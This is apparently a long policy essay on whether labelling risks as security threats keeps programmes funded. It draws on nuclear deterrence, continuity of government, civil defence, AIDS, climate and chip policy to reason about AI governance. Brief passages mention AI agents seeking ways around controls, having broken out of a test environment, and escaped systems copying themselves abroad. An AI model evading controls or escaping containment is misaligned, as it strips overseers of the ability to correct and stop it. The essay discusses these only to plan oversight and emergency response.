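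Later work showed that fires from modern weapons would be predictable enough to include in damage estimates and would often do much more damage than blast. The government had therefore underestimated the damage its weapons would do, and had built more warheads, and more powerful ones, than its war plans required. Planners came close to including fire in the early 1990s. Despite its money, staff and decades of attention, the organisation had not corrected the error, because it had defined its task in a way that left fire out.

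States show a similar preference in how they treat the risk of an accidental launch. Some of their spending reduces that risk. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Defense Department's command, communications and early-warning systems to cost $154 billion over the decade, and one of their functions is to rule out false alarms. But, as Rendall notes, governments have not taken even the modest step of de-alerting, which means keeping missiles in a condition that prevents a quick launch. They have a reason to hesitate, because two states hurrying to put their missiles back on alert could turn a crisis into a war. Still, their choice shows that states usually put protection against an enemy ahead of protection against an accident when the two conflict.

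### What deterrence may have achieved

Although luck alone could explain the absence of great-power war since 1945, it is reasonable to give deterrence some of the credit, along with trade, alliances and the memory of two world wars. According to Rendall, great-power wars have averaged about two a century in modern times. If they began at random at that rate, the chance of 81 years without one would be e^(−0.02 × 81), or about 20 percent.

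The scholars Kenneth Waltz and Lawrence Freedman take the absence of nuclear war as evidence that deterrence is reliable. Rendall replies that a rare event would probably not have happened yet. Even with a yearly risk of 1 percent, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 75 years is 47 percent. He compares deterrence to an airline. Passengers mostly owe a safe landing to good pilots and engineers, but an airline that flies for long enough will have a crash. Lewis-Jones cites a war game about Taiwan in which 3 of 15 runs ended in a large nuclear exchange between the United States and China. Players in a war game risk nothing, so the real risk could be lower, but it would have to be far lower to be comforting.

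Rendall's claim that nuclear war is nearly certain in the long run depends on the yearly risk staying above some minimum. If the risk began at 1 percent and halved every twenty-five years, the chance of never having a nuclear war would be about 60 percent. Rendall accepts that risks can fall, and hopes that humanity can get through the next few centuries until political or technological change makes the weapons harmless. On that view, deterrence can be a sensible way to gain time, but he complains that governments have done little with the time they gained.

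States have reduced the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000 today, so lock-in did not prevent deep cuts once relations between the superpowers improved. South Africa gave up its entire arsenal. But the remaining warheads are still enough for a catastrophe, and according to Defense Daily, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons found that the United States and other nuclear powers spent more on the weapons in 2025 than the year before.

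### What carries over to AI

AI has much in common with the bomb. Companies and armed forces get the benefits now, while the worst harm may come under another government. Data centres and chip factories bring money to particular places, and a named rival makes the cost easier to defend. A national AI programme could therefore last as long as the submarine fleet has without protecting the country from the programme's own systems.

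Precautions against loss of control would need similar support. A government could set up a permanent centre that tested every major model and kept staff on duty around the clock to respond to incidents. One percent of the yearly nuclear budget would give it about $950 million a year. If it employed two thousand people in Ohio, at least two senators would have a reason to defend it when public interest faded. The precautions would then continue by default unless a president closed the centre. Eden's history suggests giving outsiders access to the centre's methods, because a centre that belonged to the armed forces might become excellent at measuring whether AI systems complete their missions but never learn to measure whether they stay under control.

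Nuclear states have some experience of protecting themselves from their own weapons. In the 1960s the United States began fitting warheads with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use. Some commanders feared that the locks would get in the way during a war, but an arsenal with locks could still deter the Soviet Union. A defence ministry might likewise accept controls on AI that left its systems effective, especially if they made those systems more dependable. It would be less willing to accept a long delay before using a new system. The controls would also be harder to build than warhead locks, because AI agents can look for ways around them and have already broken out of a test environment.

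Rivals may help one another with safety, within limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes Jeffrey Ding's study of US cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. He found that sharing the more complex techniques required close technical work and considerable trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. An American laboratory that explained to Chinese researchers how it keeps a model under control might also have to reveal how the model works.

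It is uncertain how long precautions against AI would have to last. Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which accumulate for as long as a dangerous situation continues, from transition risks, which arise during a change from one situation to another. Nuclear war is a state risk. Many researchers treat superintelligence as a transition risk, because they expect the danger to be mostly over once someone has solved alignment. If they are right, a few years of intense effort might be enough, and the urgency created by treating AI as a security threat would help. However, Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung argue that alignment may be a long and untidy process with no single moment of success. A government would then have to maintain its precautions for as long as it used the systems, through many terms of office in which nothing went wrong.

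## What continuity of government and civil defence planning protected

From the 1950s, the United States also ran two programmes to prepare for the failure of deterrence. Continuity of government consisted of the plans, sites and lines of succession that would keep the state's leadership working after a catastrophic attack. Civil defence was meant to protect the population, mainly by preparing shelters against fallout, the radioactive dust that settles after a nuclear explosion. Both were labelled as security programmes and dealt with the same unlikely war. The government still maintains and rehearses its continuity plans, but Congress underfunded civil defence for most of its existence and repealed the law behind it in 1994.

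### How a government plans to survive

Succession rules determine who takes over when a leader dies. The vice president is first in line to the US presidency, followed by the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate, and then cabinet members in the order Congress created their departments. One cabinet member stays away from the State of the Union address so that a single bomb cannot kill the whole line. Departments keep similar lists for their own senior posts.

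If an entire headquarters is lost, devolution passes its legal authority to officials elsewhere who already have the records and communications they need. If an attack destroyed the Treasury building, for example, staff in another city could keep making the government's payments without waiting for anyone to appoint them. Leaders who survive can move to relocation sites such as Mount Weather, a bunker complex in the Virginia mountains.

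Planners decide in advance which work has to continue, because no government could do everything from a bunker. The White House's *National Security and Homeland Security Presidential Directive* (2007) set out eight "National Essential Functions". The first were preserving constitutional government, visible leadership and defence against enemies, and the last were recovery from the attack, the economy, and public health and welfare. Departments had to be able to work from another site within twelve hours, keep going for up to thirty days and test their plans every year. The directive is public, but the heading on one copy of the White House's *National Continuity Policy* mentions top-secret annexes.

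Presidents of both parties have maintained the policy. Barack Obama issued a new version in 2016, and Donald Trump endorsed it in the White House's *Executive Order 13961* (2020). On 19 January 2025, his last full day in office, Joe Biden replaced it with National Security Memorandum 32. The White House's *Executive Order on the Partial Revocation of Executive Order 13961* (2025), issued the same day, gave the Restricted Principals Committee part of the responsibility. Two months later, under Trump again, the White House (2025) ordered a review of all continuity policies, including Biden's memorandum. The outcome is unclear, but the review's declared aim was to reach "an enduring readiness posture", which suggests it was not meant to end the programme.

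### The bunker under the Greenbrier

Congress once had its own bunker beneath the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia. President Eisenhower thought the hotel would make a perfect cover, according to KUNC's *The Secret Bunker Congress Never Used* (2011). When workers began digging in the late 1950s, the hotel told guests that the hole was for a conference centre, which was partly true. The Federation of American Scientists describes concrete walls two feet thick, a chamber for each house of Congress and a larger room for joint sessions. These rooms doubled as the hotel's exhibition hall, so for three decades visitors walked through part of the bunker without knowing it.

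The maintenance crew posed as the hotel's television repair company, and a tour guide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) that about a fifth of their work was repairing televisions. The crew also kept replacing the stored food, which could feed the occupants for up to six months. Many local people had guessed something was going on. One resident said in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Town That Kept Its Nuclear Bunker a Secret for Three Decades* that locals didn't discuss it with outsiders.

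The bunker had a serious flaw. It was about four hours' drive from Washington, and by the time it was ready a Soviet missile could arrive in about half an hour. Unless Congress had left during the crisis that came before a war, most members would have died in the capital. The walls could keep out fallout but could not have survived a direct hit, so the site also depended on the Soviet Union not knowing about it. Tip O'Neill, a Speaker of the House who did know, recalled that he "kind of lost interest" when officials told him his wife could not come. (A former manager insisted that there were plans to make room for families, as the Nuclear Museum recounts.)

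Despite all this, the work continued under eight presidents until 1992, when the journalist Ted Gup revealed the bunker in the Washington Post and the government closed it. The Soviet Union had dissolved a few months earlier, so officials may have welcomed a reason to close it.

### 11 September 2001

The larger programme got its first real use nine years later. Shortly before ten in the morning on 11 September 2001, the White House asked the military to put continuity measures into effect. Vice President Dick Cheney was already in a bunker under the White House. President Bush, who had been in Florida, flew to air bases in Louisiana and Nebraska before returning to Washington that evening. Helicopters took the leaders of Congress to Mount Weather, while most other members left the Capitol with little idea where to go.

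After the September 11 attacks, about a hundred senior officials began taking turns living and working at secret sites outside the capital. The Washington Post reported in March 2002 that they were still doing so, and some congressional leaders said that nobody had told them. The plans had preserved the line of succession, although Bush had trouble staying in touch with Washington from his aircraft. They did not protect office workers in New York and were not designed to do so.

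### Shelters for everyone else

*American Civil Defense 1945* (Blanchard, 1986), by a planner at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes a civil defence programme whose budget requests were mostly refused. In 1951 the new civil defence agency asked for $403 million, including $250 million to start a national shelter system. Its officials could not tell Congress what that shelter money would buy or how many lives it would save. Its director had also made an offhand guess that complete protection would cost $300 billion, and opponents quoted the figure for years. In 1957 a panel of advisers recommended spending $25 billion on fallout shelters, which it said would save nearly half of the people who would otherwise be casualties. Eisenhower refused because he wanted a balanced budget and calmer relations with Moscow.

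President Kennedy took shelters more seriously. In May 1961 he told Congress that shelters could not deter an attack, but the country needed them as insurance against an accident or an irrational enemy. In July, during the Berlin crisis, he promised on television to tell every citizen how to protect their family. In response, many people considered shelters for their own gardens, a surge of interest that American Heritage's *The fallout-shelter craze of 1961* calls a "spectacular bubble". They also began to argue about whether a family could rightly shut out its neighbours, by force if necessary.

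Kennedy's officials preferred public shelters in existing buildings. Congress granted their full request of $207.6 million to find suitable basements and stock them with food and water. An early survey found room for 60 million people, and Kennedy estimated that preparing the shelters would cost $3 to $4 per person. By his death in November 1963, the survey had found 110 million places, 14 million of them with supplies.

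By then Congress had lost interest. According to Blanchard, public concern had fallen almost to its earlier level by early 1962, months after the Berlin crisis. Kennedy, who disliked the uproar over private shelters, had stopped making speeches about them. The Cuban missile crisis revived interest, and in September 1963 the House passed a bill to subsidise shelters in schools, hospitals and similar buildings. A month later the House subcommittee that controlled the money cut that year's request from $346.9 million to $87.8 million. Its chairman, Albert Thomas, said, "We're not building any fallout shelters, period."

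The bill died in the Senate the following March. Senator Henry Jackson would not go ahead without a clear sign that President Johnson wanted it. Stewart Pittman, who ran the programme, phoned the White House from outside the hearing room, and an adviser promised to call back. Nobody did, so Pittman went in without any sign of Johnson's support to show the senators. He resigned within days.

| Request | Asked for ($ million) | Granted ($ million) | Share granted |
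|---|---|---|---|
| Truman, 1951 | 403 | 31.75 | 8% |
| Kennedy, during the Berlin crisis | 207.6 | 207.6 | 100% |
| Johnson, first year | 358 | 105.2 | 29% |
| Johnson, last year | 77.3 | 60.5 | 78% |
| Ford, for 1977 | 76 | 87 | 114% |
| Reagan, for 1984 | 253 | 169 | 67% |

These are Blanchard's figures, not adjusted for inflation. Congress granted a larger share of the funding requested under Johnson and Ford mainly because presidents had stopped asking for much. Under Nixon the government stopped stocking shelters in peacetime and gave more of the budget to preparing for floods and storms. Reagan proposed a seven-year, $4.2 billion programme, but critics accused him of preparing to fight a nuclear war, and Congress paid for only a fraction of the increase. Blanchard blames politics for the failure and cites government studies estimating that civil defence would have saved tens of millions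 of lives. He worked for the agency responsible, and the studies depended on assumptions about the size of the attack, but they make it hard to argue that Congress dropped shelters simply because they were useless.

### Why one programme lasted

Total cost, rather than cost per person, explains part of the difference. By the usual estimate, the Greenbrier bunker, built for Congress, cost about $14 million and had roughly 1,100 beds, or nearly $13,000 a bed. The $25 billion that Eisenhower refused to spend on shelters came to about $145 for each American. The bunker therefore cost almost ninety times as much per person, but the national shelter system would have cost nearly 1,800 times as much in total.

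A small programme is also easier to hide. Most members of Congress never knew about the Greenbrier, so they did not argue every year over whether it would work, whereas shelter funding had to go through Albert Thomas's appropriations subcommittee annually. Self-interest cannot fully explain the Greenbrier's survival, because most of the people it would have saved did not know about it. A few leaders and a permanent staff were enough to keep it going.

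They also needed the public to take part. Owners had to offer their basements, local officials had to organise supplies, and families had to know where to go. Any of them could refuse, and the preparations reminded them all of a war they preferred not to think about. Voters may reward prevention they can see, as Gilens and colleagues argue, but the quarrels of 1961 suggest that visible prevention can also frighten people and set them against one another, at least when it requires something of them.

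Strategy mattered too, because both programmes carried the security label but only continuity of government fitted the nation's main security plan. Deterrence requires someone with the authority to order retaliation, so a government that could survive an attack made the threat more believable. Shelters did less for deterrence, and some strategists thought they did harm, because under mutual assured destruction a country that protected its population might seem to be preparing to strike first. Blanchard thinks this reasoning probably decided the matter in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences.

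Switzerland and Finland show that a democracy can protect its population by taking a different approach. Since the 1960s, Swiss law has required shelter space for new housing, and the country has enough places for nearly all of its roughly nine million people. Owners who do not build a shelter generally pay a fee towards a public one. Finland requires shelters in larger buildings and has about 4.8 million places for 5.6 million people. People in Helsinki use some of the shelters as sports halls and car parks.

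In both countries the cost of a shelter is a small part of the price of each building, so no legislature has to approve an alarming total. Both also have compulsory military service, which may make a duty to build shelters seem less strange. Neither had nuclear weapons, so shelters could not undermine a strategy of retaliation. Fear of war helped to pass these laws, but routine building regulation has kept them working, as it does with rules on fire escapes in hotels. This reliance on routine regulation is close to risk-based securitization.

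### Fantasy documents

Some disaster plans would protect nobody. In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Clarke (1999) studied plans for rebuilding society after a nuclear war, evacuating huge numbers of people after a reactor meltdown and cleaning up enormous oil spills. The planners had little or no experience of such disasters and no realistic way to test their ideas. Clarke calls these plans "fantasy documents" and argues that they could not work, but that they reassured the public and let organisations appear to be in control.

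One American civil defence plan in the mid-1950s was for people fleeing the cities to dig trenches beside the highways and cover them with tarpaper against the fallout. From 1954 to 1961 the government held a yearly exercise, Operation Alert, in dozens of cities. Educating the public was one of its main purposes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout*. Oakes (1993), in *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality*, treats the civil defence of the period as an effort to mobilise Americans' imagination for nuclear war. An exercise can achieve that aim even if the plan behind it is hopeless.

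Plans to protect the state can be fantasies too. Time's *The Doomsday Blueprints* describes officials whose job was to rescue the Declaration of Independence and the masterpieces of the National Gallery. The plan to move Congress to the Greenbrier may be another example. Most members did not know the bunker existed, so they could hardly practise moving there. The secrecy that protected the budget also prevented anyone from finding out whether the plan worked.

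Clarke's critics could answer that practice makes a plan real. The best evidence comes from the World Trade Center, where a bomb exploded in 1993. Afterwards Rick Rescorla, head of security at the bank Morgan Stanley, made its employees rehearse walking down the stairs several times a year. On 11 September nearly all of the bank's roughly 2,700 people in the south tower got out. Rescorla went back to look for others and died. Nobody had foreseen that particular attack, but the drills had taught people how to get out of the building, which is useful in almost any emergency.

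Exercises help less if nobody acts on the results. In July 2004, Louisiana officials rehearsed their response to a fictional Hurricane Pam that flooded New Orleans. They learned that many residents had no car and would be left behind. FEMA put off some of the follow-up work for lack of money, and Katrina struck thirteen months after the exercise. To judge whether a plan is real, one should ask what problems the last exercise revealed and who paid to fix them.

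### Whom AI emergency plans protect

Suppose that malware written by an AI system shuts down card payments and the water supply in a large city for two weeks. Continuity planning would keep ministers in contact and the central bank open. This would help residents, because officials would need to send water tankers. But whether residents had drinking water on the third day would depend on stored water, engineers who could run the pumps by hand, and instructions that households had received beforehand. An AI emergency plan should be judged by what it would do for people like them, who have no part in running the state.

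Most of the exercises governments held or announced in 2026 were for institutions. In May the G7 countries rehearsed their response to a large cyberattack on the financial sector (Bank of Canada, *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)*, 2026). In October Japan's finance minister said the group would also hold tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imaginary crisis, on the risks of AI to finance, but the group had not set a date (EconoTimes, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2026). In a July tabletop exercise, members of Congress had to respond to Chinese attacks on American infrastructure, so the danger again came from a foreign rival (DiMolfetta, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, 2026).

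Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for the future of AI that summer, as Aldane reported in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. They help officials check whether a policy would still make sense if AI developed unexpectedly, which is useful but very different from practising how to respond to a catastrophe.

The United States has had a plan for severe cyberattacks since 2016. A draft update from December 2024 ranks incidents from level zero to level five, or "black", which covers an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, still described the update as a draft in November 2026. The scale counts danger to ordinary people, and an AI system out of control could reach level five through the damage it did.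 Stopping it might be a different problem from expelling a hacker, especially if it had copied itself to other countries.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote that draft. In June 2024 it also ran the first federal exercise with industry on AI security incidents, a four-hour session for more than fifty experts. CISA works with the companies that supply water and power, so it is the closest thing to a civil defence agency for this kind of emergency. Yet the White House left it out of its new AI task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts said this omission could make it harder for the task force to work with those companies.

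*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House has also been secretly developing safety measures with AI companies. Secrecy could help the measures last, as it helped the Greenbrier bunker, but water engineers cannot rehearse a plan they have not seen.

Another proposal would have the government classify AI itself as critical infrastructure. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports that this would give the industry access to federal services and help protect models and data centres from attack. That might prevent some disasters, such as the theft of a dangerous model, but it would mainly defend AI companies against outsiders. Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission*, propose a compact that comes closer to meeting the test because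 it includes safeguards to protect infrastructure from autonomous AI.

Researchers have done most of the detailed work on loss of control. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the federal government could detect and respond to it, and *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) called for emergency protocols. In May 2026, Ross Gruetzemacher of the Transformative Futures Institute set out a framework for containing an escaped system, neutralising the threat, and making infrastructure and institutions more resilient. Gruetzemacher notes that very little earlier work deals with what to do after control has failed.

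After a simulation of such a crisis described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, participant Peter Huang said, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". He doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover every possibility. If he is right, a detailed manual on rogue AI would probably be one of Clarke's fantasy documents. Measures that help in many emergencies, such as manual controls at waterworks and a way to pay for food when the banks are offline, would be easier to test and useful even if no AI system ever escaped.

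Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event, Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. They expect it to be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water, and many people in the industry think it will come within a year. Much of their planning concerns the political reaction. They want to influence how Congress legislates afterwards, and are hurrying to educate its members. After the Berlin crisis, the public's interest in shelters lasted less than a year. If an AI emergency gives governments as little time, they may well adopt whatever plans are ready, and at present the companies are putting more effort into their own plans than anyone is putting into plans for the public.

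## Whether the security label lasts: AIDS, climate change and semiconductors

Health, environment and industry ministries dealt with AIDS, climate change and semiconductors before anyone called them security threats, much as technology ministries have dealt with AI. Unlike nuclear war, which was a military matter from the start, these cases can show what happens when politicians add the security label later. All three received attention and some money after they were labelled, but the label was often only part of the reason.

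### AIDS

On 10 January 2000 the UN Security Council debated AIDS in Africa, the first time it had discussed a disease as a threat to peace and security. Al Gore, then the American vice president, took the chair. Many governments feared that AIDS would kill enough soldiers, teachers and officials to weaken armies and perhaps bring down states. That July the Council adopted Resolution 1308, warning that the epidemic could endanger stability. The resolution's requests were much narrower, mostly concerning training, testing and prevention for UN peacekeepers, and it provided no money.

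In 2003, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years for what became the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR). According to *The U.S. President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR)* (2026), by the American health research organisation KFF, direct US aid for HIV abroad rose from $822 million in 2003 to $5.0 billion in 2010. Congress has appropriated more than $130 billion for the programme, more than any country has ever committed to a single disease, and PEPFAR reports that it has saved about 26 million lives. Direct aid was still $4.7 billion in the 2026 budget, but because prices had risen by about half since 2010, it bought over a third less than it had then.

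This record is impressive by the four signs of weight, but it is less clear that the security label produced it. Bush called the programme "a work of mercy", and the Bush Center (2026) still quotes his explanation that Americans believe in "the value and dignity of every human life". Christian conservatives had taken up the cause. The price of a year's treatment had also dropped from more than $10,000 to about $300, which made it possible to treat millions of people in poor countries. AIDS did terrible damage, but the armies and states of southern Africa did not collapse. Spending kept rising for years after this was clear, which suggests that fear of collapse was not the main reason for it.

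The security label probably helped at first. It brought AIDS to the attention of presidents and foreign ministers who had left it to health officials, and that may have made Bush's request easier to accept. But even within the UN, officials kept discussing AIDS mainly as a problem of health, development and human rights, so some scholars doubt that anyone ever fully securitized it.

In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), Stefan Elbe, a scholar of international relations, considered whether AIDS should be labelled a security threat. He accepted that the label could attract attention and money, but feared that it would shift the work from civil society to armed forces and intelligence agencies, which have the power to override patients' civil liberties. Governments might treat their soldiers and elites first, because those people matter most to security. Describing the illness as an overwhelming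 threat could also undo years of effort to reduce fear of people who had it. He also feared that aid would come to depend on narrow national interest instead of altruism. Elbe thought that securitization theory could not settle whether to use the label, but that people who knew the dangers could reduce them.

PEPFAR avoided most of these dangers. Civilian agencies ran nearly all of it, and by 2024 it was supporting treatment for 20.6 million people, very few of whom were soldiers or officials. It may have avoided these dangers because Bush had relied so little on the security argument.

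### What happened to AIDS funding after 2024

The Trump administration disrupted PEPFAR in January 2025 by freezing foreign aid. It later dissolved the US Agency for International Development, which had run more of the programme than any other agency. US payments for HIV work abroad fell from $6.7 billion in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV in Low- and Middle-Income Countries in 2025*. Congress had voted about as much money as before, but the administration did not pay all of it out.

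PEPFAR had as much legal protection as most programmes get. It is a permanent part of US law, and Congress had renewed its terms four times, though the last renewal, in 2024, was for only one year because the programme had been caught up in the dispute over abortion. But permanent laws and yearly votes did not oblige the executive to keep clinics open. In *US actions harm global efforts to prevent and treat HIV*, Ungar (2026) describes a survey of organisations that had received PEPFAR money, run by the AIDS research foundation amfAR, and reports that cancelled grants had closed more than 1,700 of their clinics and other sites and eliminated over 16,000 full-time jobs. Fewer than a quarter of the organisations replied, and they may not be typical.

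Prevention suffered most. During the freeze, the administration allowed treatment, testing and measures to stop mothers from infecting their babies, but it restricted preventive drugs to pregnant or breastfeeding women. By late 2025 PEPFAR was supporting about as many people on treatment as a year earlier, but far fewer people were being tested, starting treatment or taking preventive drugs. This resembles the preference for relief over preparedness that Healy and Malhotra found in American disaster spending. When pills run out, doctors know which patients are affected, but nobody can identify the people who would have escaped infection.

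The administration has since promised a new preventive injection for up to three million people, but it also plans to hand responsibility to the countries concerned and spend $7.3 billion less over five years than in the previous five. A House bill for 2027 would cut direct aid by 8 percent, much less than the fall in payments in 2025. Worldwide, 32.1 million of the 40 million people with HIV were on treatment in November 2026, but poorer countries were $4.3 billion short of what they needed, according to Global Issues' *Decades of gains against AIDS could unravel as HIV funding dries up* (2026).

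The security label can't fairly be blamed for this, because the administration cut almost every kind of foreign aid. Other governments had lost interest much earlier, though their diplomats had heard the same warnings in the Security Council. Their combined HIV funding halved from $3.2 billion in 2011 to $1.6 billion in 2025, leaving the programme dependent on one donor whose support could change with an election.

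A smaller part of the American aid budget has "security" in its name. Global health security funding pays for detecting and containing new outbreaks, and it has been far less steady than PEPFAR's. KFF's *Breaking Down the U.S. Global Health Budget by Program Area* (2026) shows funding rising in response to epidemics. Ebola brought $909 million for this work in 2015, and Zika brought another $145.5 million in 2016. Congress topped up the budget with leftover Ebola money in 2018 and 2019. Covid-19 brought $750 million in 2021, but the total has fallen every year for the past few years. Even so, some of the gains have lasted. Health security received 10 percent of the global health budget in 2026, up from 3 percent in 2017.

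### Climate change

Britain brought climate change to the Security Council on 17 April 2007, and more than fifty governments spoke. China and Russia doubted that the Council was the right place for the subject, and many developing countries objected that it was taking over work from UN bodies in which every state has a vote. The Council agreed on nothing that day. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution to make climate change a regular part of the Council's work on preventing conflict, and Russia vetoed it. After fourteen years, an essential part of the audience at the Council still refused to accept the securitizing move.

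American defence planners were easier to persuade. In 2007 a group of retired generals and admirals called climate change a "threat multiplier", meaning that it would aggravate conflicts with other causes. By 2010 the Pentagon was describing it in its main strategy review as an important influence on future security. For 2023 the Pentagon asked for $3.1 billion to deal with climate change, about 0.4 percent of its total request, including roughly $2 billion to make military bases more resilient. Hurricane Michael had damaged nearly every building at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida in 2018, so commanders had a reason to want stronger buildings whether or not climate change was labelled a security threat.

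Most American money for reducing emissions came from outside security policy. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered hundreds of billions of dollars in tax credits and other support for clean energy, and its sponsors talked mainly about jobs, energy bills and industry. The security label helped the armed forces adapt to climate change but did little to slow it, so the state protected itself first, as it had with continuity of government.

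Even this modest position depended on who was president. The US intelligence agencies had included climate change in their annual threat assessment for more than a decade, but they left it out in March 2025. The evidence had changed very little since the previous assessment, which was written under a different president. The National Security Strategy published that December rejected climate change as a harmful ideology. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also ended climate work at the Pentagon, although engineers can still strengthen sea walls at naval bases if they describe the work differently.

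This counts against the argument that security agencies outlast elections. The analysts were career officials, and many presumably still thought that drought and rising seas mattered. But they work for presidential appointees, and permanent staff can keep an issue on the list only while both parties tolerate it. Democrats and Republicans have always agreed, by contrast, that Russian missiles are dangerous. Climate policies without the security label did not fare much better, though, since Congress cut short many of the 2022 tax credits in July 2025.

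### Whether security language persuades doubters

Campaigners had hoped that talking about national security would win over conservatives who distrusted environmentalists. In December 2010 researchers tested this on a nationally representative sample of 1,127 Americans. They had already sorted people into six groups, from the "Alarmed", who wanted action on climate change, to the "Dismissive", who did not believe in it. Each person read one of three newspaper-style articles of about 610 words, assigned at random. All three had the same structure and described the dangers of climate change and the benefits of action, but one focused on the environment, another on public health and the third on national security. Participants clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful and those that made them angry.

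The health article produced the most hope and the least anger. The security article produced the least hope and the most anger, especially among the Dismissive and the "Doubtful", two groups that lean conservative. One of the two sentences that most annoyed these groups reported the Pentagon's view that global warming was a key issue for national security. The researchers suggested that doubters may have felt someone was trying to exploit a value they cared about.

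The result suggests that the security label doesn't work automatically, but it is a fairly weak test of what the label can do. Clicks measure a passing feeling, not support for a policy. The Alarmed also reacted most angrily to the security article, perhaps because the danger itself angered them. Each article reached only about fifty or sixty of the Dismissive. Some of the health article's advantage may have come from the remedies it described, because the sentence that most often gave its readers hope was about towns where people could walk and cycle more easily. Such towns would be pleasant even if the climate were stable, and readers could expect to enjoy them within a few years. The researchers added that the messenger matters, so conservatives might react differently to the same words from a general they trusted.

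Later experiments have had mixed results. In one, appeals to national or economic security could change support for clean energy. In another, Americans read arguments about security, health, the economy or religious duty alongside an argument denying climate change, as they often would outside a laboratory, and the choice of argument made little difference. Researchers who emphasised the economic, community and health benefits of climate policy also failed to increase support for it. Wording probably has little influence once people have chosen sides. Far fewer people had firm opinions about AI in the early 2020s than about the climate in 2010, so there might be more room for persuasion until the parties divide over AI.

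### Semiconductors

Semiconductors, the chips used in products from cars to AI data centres, quickly became a security issue in Europe. The Berlin think tank interface points out that the European Commission's industrial strategy of March 2020 did not mention them. Then the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted supplies, and carmakers had to stop production lines because they lacked cheap components. In February 2022 the Commission proposed the European Chips Act, which came into force in September 2023. The Act was meant to mobilise €43 billion and raise the European Union's share of world chip production from about 10 percent to 20 percent by 2030.

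By then officials were talking about much more than late car deliveries. Farrand (2024), in *The Economy–Security Nexus*, connects chip policy with the EU's growing concern for "digital sovereignty", the ability to run its technology without depending on outsiders. Manakos, Carrapico and Farrand (2026), in *Promising security, delivering dependency*, conclude that the EU successfully presented access to chips as an existential matter. The audience accepted the claim, and a law and an institutional framework followed, so the move had worked by the usual tests of securitization theory.

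Europe still lacked the factories, skilled workers and raw materials to make the chips. Manakos and his co-authors call this a "performance-capacity gap" and attribute part of it to time. Securitization works by presenting action as urgent, but a modern chip factory takes years to build and a whole industry takes decades. In 2022 the American company Intel announced a large factory in the German city of Magdeburg, and the German government promised it nearly €10 billion. Intel postponed the project in 2024 and cancelled it in 2025. The Taiwanese company TSMC and its partners are building another factory in Dresden, but they expect production to begin only about four years after the Act came into force.

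The Brussels think tank Bruegel concludes that the Act underdelivered on both raising money and coordinating governments' spending. In 2024, the Commission itself forecast that Europe's share would be only 11.7 percent in 2030. In *Promising Security, Delivering Dependency* (2026, conference version), Manakos and colleagues go further and argue that the urgency that won political support also undermined the patience needed to build the industry.

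The two timescales clearly don't match, but it is harder to establish that urgency itself did the damage. Intel was losing money and cancelled projects in several countries. European governments also spent a fraction of what their competitors did, as Manakos and colleagues acknowledge, and might have spent nothing without the urgency. Urgency was just as great in the United States, where Congress provided about $52 billion for the industry in a single law in 2022. TSMC's factory in Arizona, announced in 2020, was making advanced chips by early 2025. In March 2025 President Trump called the law "horrible" and urged Congress to get rid of it, but a few months later his administration used unpaid grants under the same law to buy about a tenth of Intel. The American programme, which began with more money and firmer commitments, proved hard to abandon.

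Long building times also mean that the danger can change before the remedy is ready. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, the 20 percent target was a reasonable answer to the accidental shortages of 2020 to 2022. It now sees the main danger as other governments deliberately withholding chips, and it recommends that Europe concentrate on making things that nobody else can do without. Governments can revise their plans, and on 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Chips Act with a new one (*Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment Report*, 2026). But security language can make a poor plan harder to question in the meantime. *The paradox of semiconductors* argues that the appeal to sovereignty made it politically difficult to oppose subsidies for global corporations.

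### Using an emergency to make a longer commitment

In an emergency, politicians mostly respond to the news instead of the election calendar, which can make their horizons even shorter. Funding for health security rose and fell with Ebola, Zika and Covid-19, at intervals that had little to do with elections. Horizons became longer where somebody used the emergency to set up an arrangement that later politicians would have found hard to end.

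A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a project needs money in five yearly budgets and that the legislature has a 70 percent chance of approving it each time. The chance of getting all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. Now suppose that an emergency makes the first approval certain, but that people have calmed down by the second. The chance rises only to 0.7⁴, or 24 percent. If the legislature instead commits all the money while it is still frightened, the project needs one vote and gets it. (The figures are invented, and the votes would not really be independent, since a project that has survived three budgets has usually acquired some friends.)

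Congress did something like this for chips in 2022, and Bush's five-year request did it for AIDS on a smaller scale. PEPFAR also had millions of patients who needed a pill every day, and when the Trump administration cut the programme, it largely spared their treatment. The Pentagon's climate work had no comparable group to defend it, and a single change of president ended most of it.

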